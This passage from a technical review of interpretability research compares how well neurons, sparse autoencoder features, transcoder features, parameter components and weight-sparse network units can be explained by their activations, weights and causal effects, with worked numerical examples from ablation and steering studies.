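Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons become active when a token from the set is plausible but not certain, and that they correct the model's confidence. Suppose the earlier layers give an 80% probability that the next token is a year, but a year follows only 60% of the time in such passages. A neuron that lowers the score of every year by 1 divides the odds by about 2.7, from 4 to 1.47, bringing the probability to about 60%. The neuron improves the predictions on average, although it is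 active mainly in passages where a year usually follows.

This kind of mismatch may be common, because suppressing a token matters only if the model would otherwise give it a substantial probability. A useful suppression neuron therefore has to be active in the same situations as a prediction neuron for the same tokens, so the two may have similar activation profiles.

Gurnee and colleagues inferred the suppression from the weights, not from an intervention. Such an inference is more reliable near the end of the network than in earlier layers, but the entropy neurons show that it can mislead even there.

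### Turning an attention head off

The weights also predicted the effect of neurons that act on attention heads, and Gurnee and colleagues did intervene on these neurons. A head gives each position in the text a share of its attention, with the shares adding up to 1, and outputs the average of the vectors it reads from those positions, weighted by the shares.

Many heads give most of their attention to the marker at the start of the text. In GPT-2's median head, the vector read from this marker is 19.4 times shorter than the average vector read from other tokens, so a head that attends mostly to the marker outputs very little. Suppose a head gives 40% of its attention to the marker and 60% to a word whose vector has a length of 10. Ignoring the marker's small vector, the output has a length of 6. If the marker's share rises to 90%, the length falls to 1.

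A neuron can cause this by writing to the stream before the head reads from it. The head multiplies the stream by a matrix W_Q to produce a query, and compares the query with a key vector for each position. The larger the dot product of the query and a key, the more attention that position receives. The team scored each pair of neuron and head by

h = w_outᵀ W_Qᵀ k_start

where w_out is scaled to a length of 1 and k_start is the marker's key. This is how much the neuron adds to the dot product for the marker per unit of activation. A positive score suggests that the neuron weakens the head, and a negative score suggests that it strengthens it.

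The score could be misleading because the same change in the query also affects the dot products for all other positions. If they all rose equally, the attention would stay the same. The team therefore checked the score with path ablation. The neuron in the first section's example, which weakens a head in layer 5, had the highest score for that head of any neuron in layer 4, so its effect was correctly predicted from the weights. The researchers show similar results for five more neurons.

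These tests confirm the mechanism in selected pairs, but they do not show how often a high score is right. They also measure the effect on one head, not on the model's final predictions. Still, nothing in a list of a neuron's most activating texts would indicate that the neuron controls a particular head.

### Describing both sides of a feature

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested thousands of units to see how well their activations reveal their effects. Most were features learned by sparse autoencoders, but some were neurons from one model. The researchers compared the standard description of each unit, based on the texts that activate it most, with two based on the model's output.

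The first, VocabProj, normalises a unit's writing weights and scores tokens with a single matrix multiplication by W_U. A language model then writes a description based on the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.

The second, TokenChange, is an intervention. The researchers run the model on 32 random passages, then run it again with the unit's activation fixed at a high value. They base the description on the tokens whose scores change most. Unlike VocabProj, TokenChange includes whatever later layers do with the unit's contribution.

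The team tested each description on inputs and on outputs. In the input test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation. In the output test, the team steered the unit and two random units, and had the model being studied write 12 short texts for each. A language model judge then had to pick the set that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. The team adjusted the steering strength so that it changed the model's predictions by similar amounts for different units.

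| Basis of the description | Input test, neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | Output test, residual-stream features in Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Most activating texts | 85.6% | 49.2% |
| VocabProj | 71.2% | 56.5% |
| TokenChange | 74.0% | 54.9% |

Descriptions based on activations were better at predicting activations, and those based on outputs were usually better at predicting effects. But the texts that activated a unit most still did better than chance on the output test, so activations contain some information about effects.

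Combining the sources worked best. For Gemma-2, Gur-Arieh and colleagues report gains of 6 to 10 points over the best single description on both tests. One feature, for example, is active on sentences about competition in business and finance and promotes words about war. Together, these two facts suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

The team also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 Gemma-2 features. In 41% of cases the descriptions were similar. In 23% the VocabProj description was a more general version of the other, and in another 23% the two covered different aspects that made sense together. In the remaining 13% the descriptions had no clear relation. The comparison used only descriptions that had passed both tests, so it does not show how often the two agree across all features.

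Output descriptions can also help to find inputs that activate a unit. In some of the autoencoders for Gemma-2, up to 29% of features seemed dead, meaning no text in the dataset activated them. The team took 1,850 such features and wrote up to 1,600 prompts for each, based on the feature's VocabProj and TokenChange results. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream and 9.1% of those from the MLP layers (which contain the neurons).

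In 73% of the successful cases, the prompt was the start marker followed by a single token. The successes show that a feature can seem "dead" simply because the dataset lacked the right input. But a lone token is an unusual input, and with so many attempts, randomly chosen tokens might also have activated some features. The result is weaker evidence that the descriptions capture what the features do in ordinary text.

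### Features that detect and features that write

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how well each feature's inputs match its effects. They projected the feature's writing weights onto the vocabulary and took the top 20 tokens. The input score is the fraction of the feature's most activating tokens that appear in this list.

For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature on that prompt. They then looked at the highest-ranked token from the list and computed

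P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

where r is the token's rank among the model's predictions, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in P. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, even a token ranked 1,000th keeps more than 99% of its probability in this formula, so the score is close to the probability that steering adds.

The team scored 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models, 6,800 in all. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between scored low on both. A few features scored high on both, but most had at least one score close to zero.

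Both scores use the list derived from the writing weights, one comparing it with the unit's activations and the other with its effect on the output. The weights tend to match the activations but not the effect in early layers, and the reverse in late layers.

A feature with a low output score can still affect what the model writes. One feature in layer 8 is active on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. When the researchers steered it strongly, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature seems to represent the current word, and later layers use it to predict what follows. By contrast, a feature in layer 22 with "hair" at the top of its list has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero. Steering it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

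Features that scored high on both often behaved more like the first example. One with "contact" at the top of its list made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

Arad and colleagues then tested whether the output score helps to choose features for steering. They counted how often tokens from a feature's list appeared in the steered text. Without selection, the average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text. When they kept only features with an output score above 0.9, the average rose to between 1.1 and 1.4. Random selections of the same size made no significant difference. Choosing late layers alone does not explain the gain, because features there averaged about 0.8 before selection.

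This measure shares its token list with the output score, so some improvement was likely. A more independent test comes from AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model rates whether steered text includes a concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. The team reports an improvement of two to three times over the scores that AxBench's creators had published for such features. But much of this gain came before any selection:

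| Gemma-2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Features, as AxBench's creators reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Features in the replication, unselected | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

In the replication, selection improved the scores by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. Prompting for the concept still worked much better, even though its score covers all the concepts and the selected average leaves out those whose features failed the threshold.

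Later work supports the view that activations alone are a poor basis for choosing features to steer. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the common practice of picking the features whose activations correlate most with the desired behaviour was suboptimal across several tasks and steering methods. Features close to the output can also fail. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), 46% of the features in layer 36 of a 9-billion-parameter model did not respond even at the highest steering strength tested, compared with 2.7% in layer 20.

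### Are selective units more important?

An older dispute about image networks concerns whether a clear activation profile shows that a unit matters at all. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit prefers one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on its preferred class and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 4 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.6. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

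The team then set each unit's activation to zero and measured how much the network's loss increased on test images. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and this increase was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selective units were no more important than others.

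Combining data from different layers could have produced some of the negative correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by ablating it, because selectivity increases with depth and ablations do more damage in early layers. When Morcos and colleagues analysed each layer separately, they found the negative relation mostly in early layers and no relation in later ones. They concluded that studying highly selective units, or searching for the input that activates a unit most, may be misleading.

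Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall performance hides a unit's role. In a network that classifies photographs into 365 kinds of place, they ablated a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A drop of 23 points in one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by just 0.06 points.

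Ablating a single unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points for more than half of the units in the same layer. The largest of 365 drops, one per class, will look substantial partly by chance, so Zhou and colleagues also ablated random directions, each a mixture of many units. Ablating a random direction lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class by less than ablating a single unit did.

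Removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy on a single class, but the relation is modest. Barrett and colleagues put the correlation at about 0.22 in magnitude, which would account for roughly 5% of the variance. They add that many highly selective units were unimportant even for individual classes.

Activations were more useful for predicting which class would be worst affected. Zhou and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to units from three copies of the network and tested it on units from two others. When given each unit's selectivity for every class, it identified the worst-affected class for 38% of units, compared with 0.3% expected from picking one of the 365 classes at random. Other descriptions based on activations worked about as well. A unit's preferred inputs can therefore help predict what kind of effect it has, even if they predict the size of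 that effect poorly.

The sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights was a better predictor of both the overall drop in accuracy and the largest drop in any one class. Morcos and colleagues found that this sum was unrelated to selectivity in their ImageNet network and negatively related to it in the CIFAR-10 network.

Other results depend on which units researchers remove and what they count as selective. Amjad and colleagues (2018) confirmed the weak relation when they ablated units one at a time, but selectivity appeared beneficial when they removed many in succession. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) calls this benefit mild. Ukita (2018) measured selectivity for edge orientation rather than class, and found that ablating the more selective units did more damage.

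### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, argued that ablation could not settle the dispute. Removing a unit from a finished network tests whether that network depends on it, but not whether the network needed selective units in the first place. They therefore controlled selectivity during training by minimising

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

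where the classification error is the standard cross-entropy. If α is negative, training penalises selectivity, and if α is positive, it rewards it. They trained 20 networks for each setting, with different random seeds.

The results for ResNet18, an 18-layer network trained on small photographs from 200 classes (Tiny ImageNet), were:

| α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
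| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | No significant difference from α = 0 |
| 5 | Higher than at α = 0 | About 25% |

Leavitt and Morcos found that reducing selectivity by about a third improved accuracy by two points, though reducing it much further eventually lowered it. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network lost no accuracy when they cut its selectivity by a factor of 2.5, and only about two points when they cut it by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tested.

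A network might satisfy the penalty by spreading each selective response across several units, so that no single unit is selective but a weighted sum of them is. The researchers checked for this by searching for the most selective weighted sums. The selectivity of these sums also fell as the penalty grew, so the networks' selectivity had not merely shifted from single units to combinations of units.

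The experiment shows that these networks can classify images well with little class selectivity, but not that selective units are unimportant in a network trained without the penalty. Zhou and colleagues' bed unit matters in the network that contains it, even if another network could recognise bedrooms without such a unit.

The index also measures only selectivity for whole classes. A curve detector responds to clocks, wheels and cups, so it would have low class selectivity even though its activations have a clear explanation. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that their results might not apply to units selective for features such as curves. The dispute therefore gives little reason to doubt the account of curve detectors, but it shows that researchers cannot infer a unit's importance from a clear activation profile.

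### How ablation can mislead

Leavitt and Morcos suggest that reliance on single-unit ablation may explain why the earlier studies disagreed. Ablating one unit at a time can miss the effect of redundant units. Suppose the correct class leads its closest rival by 3 points, with units A and B each contributing 2 and the rest of the network contributing −1. Removing either unit reduces the lead to 1, so the answer stays correct, but removing both reduces it to −1 and makes the answer wrong. An experimenter who ablates one unit at a time and records only the accuracy would conclude that neither matters. Measuring the loss would reveal the smaller lead, but even the loss would not change if a later component responded the same way to one unit as to both.

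Later layers can also compensate for an ablation. Suppose a prediction neuron adds 2 to the score of each year, and a suppression neuron in a later layer subtracts half of each score. Ablating the prediction neuron removes the 2, but the suppression neuron then subtracts 1 less, so each score falls by only 1. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons may help explain self-repair, in which later parts of a language model make up for damage to earlier ones.

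Averages can hide effects in opposite directions. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed 10% or 25% of the units in single layers of VGG-19, an image network, and found that accuracy fell sharply for some classes but improved for others.

An ablation can also put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. If a neuron's activation is always between 4 and 6, setting it to zero may cause damage simply because later layers have never received that value. Replacing the activation with its average can have the same problem. Morcos and colleagues found that this did more damage than setting it to zero in their CIFAR-10 networks, possibly because many units are usually inactive. If a unit's activation is 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest, its average is 1, which never occurs, while 0 is its usual value.

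Steering has the same problem to a greater degree, because it often raises activations far beyond their usual range. The repeated "school" may reflect how the model handles such extreme activations more than the feature's role in ordinary text.

### Better interventions

Some of these problems have partial solutions. An experimenter can avoid unusual values by replacing a unit's activation with its activation on another real input. The two inputs can differ in one respect, such as "She moved to Canada" and "She moved to Japan". If the Canada neuron carries information that the model uses, copying its activation from the first sentence into the second should shift the predictions towards Canadian topics. However, the combination of activations may be unnatural, since the other neurons still represent Japan.

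To measure what a unit contributes before later layers compensate, experimenters can hold the later components at their original activations or use path ablation. Comparing this direct effect with the total effect, measured by ordinary ablation, shows how much the rest of the network adds or cancels. The fixed-divisor test on entropy neurons worked this way. Neither measurement is always the right one, because the direct effect describes the unit's own contribution and the total effect describes what would happen if the unit were missing.

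Because units can be redundant, researchers need to ablate them in groups. Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, at each step choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered that class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference.

Experimenters can't test every group of units, because the neurons of the medium-sized GPT-2 form about 4.8 billion pairs and far more groups of three or more. They therefore have to guess which units might substitute for one another. Similar activation profiles are one clue, but a prediction neuron and a suppression neuron for the same tokens can have similar profiles and opposite effects, so units that substitute for one another need similar writing weights too.

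## Whether units other than neurons are easier to explain

If several neurons can substitute for one another and a single neuron can serve several purposes, the neuron may be the wrong unit to explain. Researchers have proposed several other units, each with its own activations, weights and effects. A researcher can therefore check whether these three are more consistent with one another than they are for neurons.

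### The case against neurons

The argument starts from the fact that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they activate on unrelated kinds of text. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on texts about contract law, 3 on texts about baseball and 0 on everything else. In a dataset of 1,000 texts, 60 are about contract law and 20 are about baseball. The 20 texts that activate the neuron most are all about baseball, so a researcher who looked only at those would call it a baseball neuron. But three quarters of the texts that activate it are about contract law, and they account for 120 of its total activation of 180.

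The neuron's weights also mix the topics. If law and baseball are perpendicular directions in the residual stream, the reading weights have a cosine of 0.83 with baseball and 0.55 with law. The neuron has only one writing vector, so it writes in the same direction whether the text is a contract or a baseball report. If that vector raises the scores of both "plaintiff" and "inning", other neurons have to cancel the increase for the word that doesn't fit the text.

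Superposition would explain why training produces such neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the counting argument that if a layer responds to far more features than it has neurons, its neurons must on average respond to more than one feature each. For example, four neurons can represent six topics if each topic activates a different pair of them, so that each neuron responds to three topics. A later unit can still detect one topic by adding the activations of that topic's two neurons and subtracting 1. If every activation is 0 or 1, the result is 1 for the right topic and 0 or less for any other. The scheme fails when two topics that share no neurons occur together, because all four neurons are then active and every topic seems to be present.

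The same study found something like this in real language models. Several neurons respond to the phrase "social security", but each also responds to many other things, sometimes more strongly. These other things differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the neurons' activations singles out the phrase even though no individual neuron does. A list of the texts that most activate any one of these neurons might not include the phrase.

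According to the argument, a neuron of this kind has no single meaning that its activations, weights and effect could all reflect. But *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cautions that superposition may not cause every polysemantic neuron. Much of the theory also comes from very small networks. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), superposition is likely to occur in real models, but it is much less certain that features will form the same geometric patterns there.

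The weights don't clearly distinguish the two kinds of neuron either. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* predicts that neurons which recognise phrases in superposition will have large reading weights and strongly negative biases. Universal neurons in GPT-2, which are often easy to interpret, also have both properties.

The three descriptions of a polysemantic neuron can still agree. Those of the law and baseball neuron are consistent if each lists both topics, and ROTATE is meant to recover such lists from the weights. The practical objection is that the lists may be long and that the same topic appears in many of them.

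The alternatives differ mainly in whether their weights belong to the model:

| Unit | Activation | Weights | Usual test of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | The model's own | The model's own | Change the activation |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | Computed by a separate network | The separate network's | Add or remove the feature's writing vector |
| Transcoder feature | Computed by a substitute for a layer | The substitute's | Change the activation in the substitute |
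| Parameter component | How strongly the input matches it, or how much the model needs it | A piece of the model's own matrices | Remove the piece from the weights |
| Neuron in a weight-sparse model | The model's own | The model's own, almost all zero | Change the activation |

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activation vector x as a longer list of feature activations z, most of them zero:

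z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each row of W_enc is one feature's reading vector, and each column of W_dec is its writing vector. As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out, standard training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_j|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using little total activation.

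In the four-neuron example, a text on one topic might give the vector (1, 1, 0, 0). An autoencoder whose features copied the neurons would need two activations of 1, giving a penalty of 2λ. A feature for the topic, with a writing vector of length 1, would need one activation of √2, giving a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the vector perfectly, so the penalty favours the topic feature.

Learned features seem easier than neurons to explain by what activates them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compared 50 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet with 50 random features, and the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. Even the neuron most correlated with a feature usually had almost nothing in common with it, so the features were not just copies of neurons. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) compared units active on factual statements and gave features an interpretability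 score of about 0.6, roughly four times that of neurons.

Which units are easier to explain can depend on the measure. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that a vision model's raw dimensions scored higher than autoencoder features on a measure of whether a unit responds to a single concept. The features scored higher when a language model wrote explanations and tested them.

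Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, point out that finding a feature does not show which of the model's weights create or use it. This holds even for a feature with a clear activation profile, because its reading and writing vectors belong to the autoencoder and the original model never uses them. The feature's effect does not follow from its activation profile either, since Arad and colleagues found that few features scored high on both inputs and outputs.

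Autoencoders are trained to reconstruct their input, so good reconstruction is not evidence that their features are the right ones. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some far more frequent than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The features the autoencoders recovered were mostly the most frequent ones.

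On real language models, the team compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which some of the vectors stayed random or close to random. These versions scored 0.87 on automated interpretability and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. In one version, each writing vector had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This restriction is fairly weak, because a vector can meet it and still have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to the starting point. Still, if nearly random features pass the usual tests, passing them is weak evidence that a feature is a real part of the model.

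Some of the tests are also unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that two standard measures could get worse as an autoencoder trained for longer. Automated interpretability was steadier. Repeated runs on one autoencoder suggested that a difference above 0.016 is probably not noise, so the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 may be real, but it is small.

### Transcoders

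A transcoder replaces a layer of neurons, so its features take part in the computation, and their virtual weights measure how strongly they connect to features in later layers. Autoencoder features at a single point in the model don't provide these connections, because they describe a vector but not how the model transforms it.

Transcoder features seem no less interpretable than autoencoder features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) compared 50 features of each kind from a Pythia model. The researchers examined them without knowing which were which, and found about as many interpretable features in both groups. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) tested a transcoder with an added linear path from input to output. It had higher automated interpretability scores than autoencoders and worsened the model's predictions less when its output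 replaced the original activations.

Researchers can test what a feature does by ablating it, as in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). The descriptions of the feature's activations, weights and behaviour can then agree well, but they describe the transcoder, which may compute the layer's output in a different way from the layer itself. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that this makes it hard to know which weights to edit to change the model's behaviour, or what the model will do on text unlike that used in the study. The connections between features also include the interference weights described earlier, so a strong connection may have no useful role.

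### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition looks for units in the model's own weights. A weight matrix W can be written as a sum of simple pieces,

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each piece reads along one vector v and writes along one vector u. A piece therefore resembles a small neuron without a nonlinear step.

However, the same matrix can be written as many such sums. For example, the matrix that copies two numbers unchanged can be split into a piece that copies along (1, 0) and a piece that copies along (0, 1). It can also be split into pieces that copy along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Nothing in the weights makes one split better than the other. But if every input lies along one of the last two directions, the second split needs only one piece per input, while the first needs both. Researchers prefer splits that need fewer pieces per input, so the choice depends on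 the model's activations.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an attribution-based method that treats all the network's weights as one long vector and looks for components that add up to it. On each input, the method uses gradients to estimate which components matter most, then trains those few to reproduce the network's output without the others. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) also looks for simple components that add up to the original weights, with only a few used on each input. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the second method is more practical because it works with pieces of single matrices and learns how important each piece is on each input.

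Removing all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once is too weak a test. If one piece adds 2 to a token's score and another subtracts 2, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it. The stochastic method therefore removes random combinations of pieces, wholly or partly. Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 version, called VPD, also searches for the combination that does the most damage.

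They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and found about 10,000 pieces in use. The model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in the text. With only the pieces marked as important, the model predicted about as well as it had after 12% of its training. The pieces also failed a harsher version of the removal test. The divergence between the original and altered predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, and 25 after 160 steps. The team doubts that complete resistance to such a search would be desirable.

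VPD distinguishes what activates a piece from when the piece matters. A piece's activation, ‖u‖(v·x), measures how strongly the input matches it. Its causal importance is a number between 0 and 1 from a second network trained to predict whether the model needs the piece on that input. A piece can have a high activation and no causal importance if later layers suppress its contribution.

One pair of pieces in an attention layer shows why both are useful. Their weights suggest that they make several attention heads attend to recent tokens. When the researchers removed pieces from the query matrix one at a time, only removing this pair's query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. But the model needs that piece at 96.7% of positions, so a list of texts on which it is active would reveal almost nothing about its role.

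VPD lost less accuracy than transcoders for a given number of active units. But the comparison measured the model's final predictions, which VPD had been trained to reproduce, whereas the transcoders had been trained to reproduce each layer's output. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained and tested the methods on matching objectives, VPD no longer led consistently, although its performance depended less on its training objective.

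They also gave a language model several texts on which a unit was active and one on which it was not, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD did about as well as layer-by-layer transcoders, provided the team ignored importances below 0.1. Its clearest advantage was that the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the team varied the number available from half to four times the original. Larger transcoders used nearly all their extra features, often by splitting broad features into narrower ones.

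The method may not carry over to larger models. Cao and colleagues applied it to single matrices in three pretrained models. In Gemma-2-2B it scored 0.20 on the intruder test, no better than guessing, while their own method scored 0.62. Their method learns features and pieces of the weights together, so that each feature switches one piece on or off. It trains each matrix to reproduce its own output instead of the model's.

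Sharing a switch does not guarantee that a piece's output is related to what activates it, so Cao and colleagues tested this too. They trained a separate autoencoder on the matrix's output and identified the feature that each of 200 pieces affected most. A language model then judged whether the piece and the feature were active on texts with similar meanings, and the team subtracted the score for random pairs. A test like this could show directly whether learned units are more consistent than neurons, but none of the four methods compared used plain neurons.

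### Networks trained with few connections

Another option is to train a network whose neurons are easier to explain from the start. An early attempt changed the activation function, which increased the number of neurons with a single meaning but made other neurons less interpretable, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024).

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the weights instead. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron read from and wrote to only a few entries of the residual stream. They also limited the activations, leaving about one in four nonzero.

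The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything else at its average activation. A circuit consists of nodes, such as neurons or entries of the stream that a component reads, and edges, the nonzero weights between them. On average, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model (one without the restriction) with the same overall loss.

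Part of this difference comes from how the team counted. They removed nodes, not individual edges, so ten nodes that feed into ten others have up to 100 edges in a dense model, even if most of the weights barely matter. In a sparse model, training has already removed most of those weights, so the smaller count is close to what training enforced. The ablations are better evidence. Keeping only the circuit preserved task performance, and removing only the circuit severely damaged it.

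The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in an early layer is active on both kinds of quotation mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. The activations, the weights and the effect all support this account. The four main components have 41 edges in all, so Gao and colleagues think someone could have found this circuit from the weights without choosing the task first.

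The account of a second circuit predicted mistakes that nobody had yet observed. The model decides how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they use a similar method.

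A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability. For a fixed total size, making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improved both circuit size and predictions, but the team had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the method to reach the ability of the best models. Some nodes also remained polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks.

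Those circuits cover only chosen tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single weight has a short explanation that holds across all of a model's training text. They set the weight to zero and recorded which predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark". To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not.

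Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.002, that recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it only everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.009, that recovers 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8, and a weight needs a score of at least 0.75 to pass. A rule that applies to more than half of all positions doesn't count.

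| Model | Passes on the text used to write the rule | Passes reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on simple stories have the same architecture, so they give the fairest comparison. Even so, the test may favour the sparse model, because each of its remaining weights tends to have a larger effect, which is easier to measure. The drop between the columns shows that a language model can easily write a rule that fits one body of text but fails on another. Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable short explanation.

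Limiting how many neurons can be active at once may be enough to make their activations easier to describe. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained a model with this limit. Explanations of its neurons predicted their activity on new text with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. This score doesn't measure how well the explanations describe what the neurons do.

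### The case for neurons

Neurons may also have looked worse than they are because of unfair comparisons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier studies often compared learned features with the entries of a layer's output vector. Those entries are not neurons, because each one combines contributions from all the neurons in the layer. A neuron with writing weights (0.6, 0.8), for example, contributes to both entries of a two-entry output. When the team used the neurons' activations instead, circuits in Llama 3.1 8B became about 100 times smaller.

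They measured a circuit on sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the model has to prefer "have" to "has". The circuit's faithfulness is

(m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

where m is the average difference between the scores of the right and wrong verbs. The three versions of m come from keeping only the circuit, fixing every unit at its average, and running the whole model. If they are 3.8, 0.5 and 4, the faithfulness is 3.3/3.5, or 94%. The team also removed the circuit and checked that the preference for the right verb disappeared.

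Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than autoencoder features under the usual way of estimating each unit's contribution. A better estimate, which treats the nonlinear steps as fixed on each input, removed this difference. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect results. This comparison is fairer than one based on reconstruction because the final measurements used the original model and neither set of units was trained on the task. It also avoids the part of the activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

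The team then traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which they sorted into six groups. Steering five of the groups changed the model's first choice in a way that fitted the descriptions. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering the sixth group, for the idea of a state, did not change the first choice.

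According to its description, one neuron was active on "is" in sentences about state capitals. Changing its activity alone made the model answer most of 50 questions with the state instead of its capital. The neuron's activations and effect therefore agree, although the team chose it because its contribution was large.

A circuit can be small even if each of its neurons has several meanings. In the example with four neurons and six topics, only two neurons are active on any one topic, and removing the other two makes no difference. Each topic's circuit therefore has only two neurons, but each neuron belongs to three circuits. Subject-verb agreement is also one narrow task, and a neuron in its circuit may do something else in other text. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

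Whether neurons are easier to explain than other units may also vary within a layer. *Darkness Visible* (2026) names the roles of 27 neurons in one layer of a language model without using learned features, but classes about 3,040 others as entangled and proposes using autoencoders on those.

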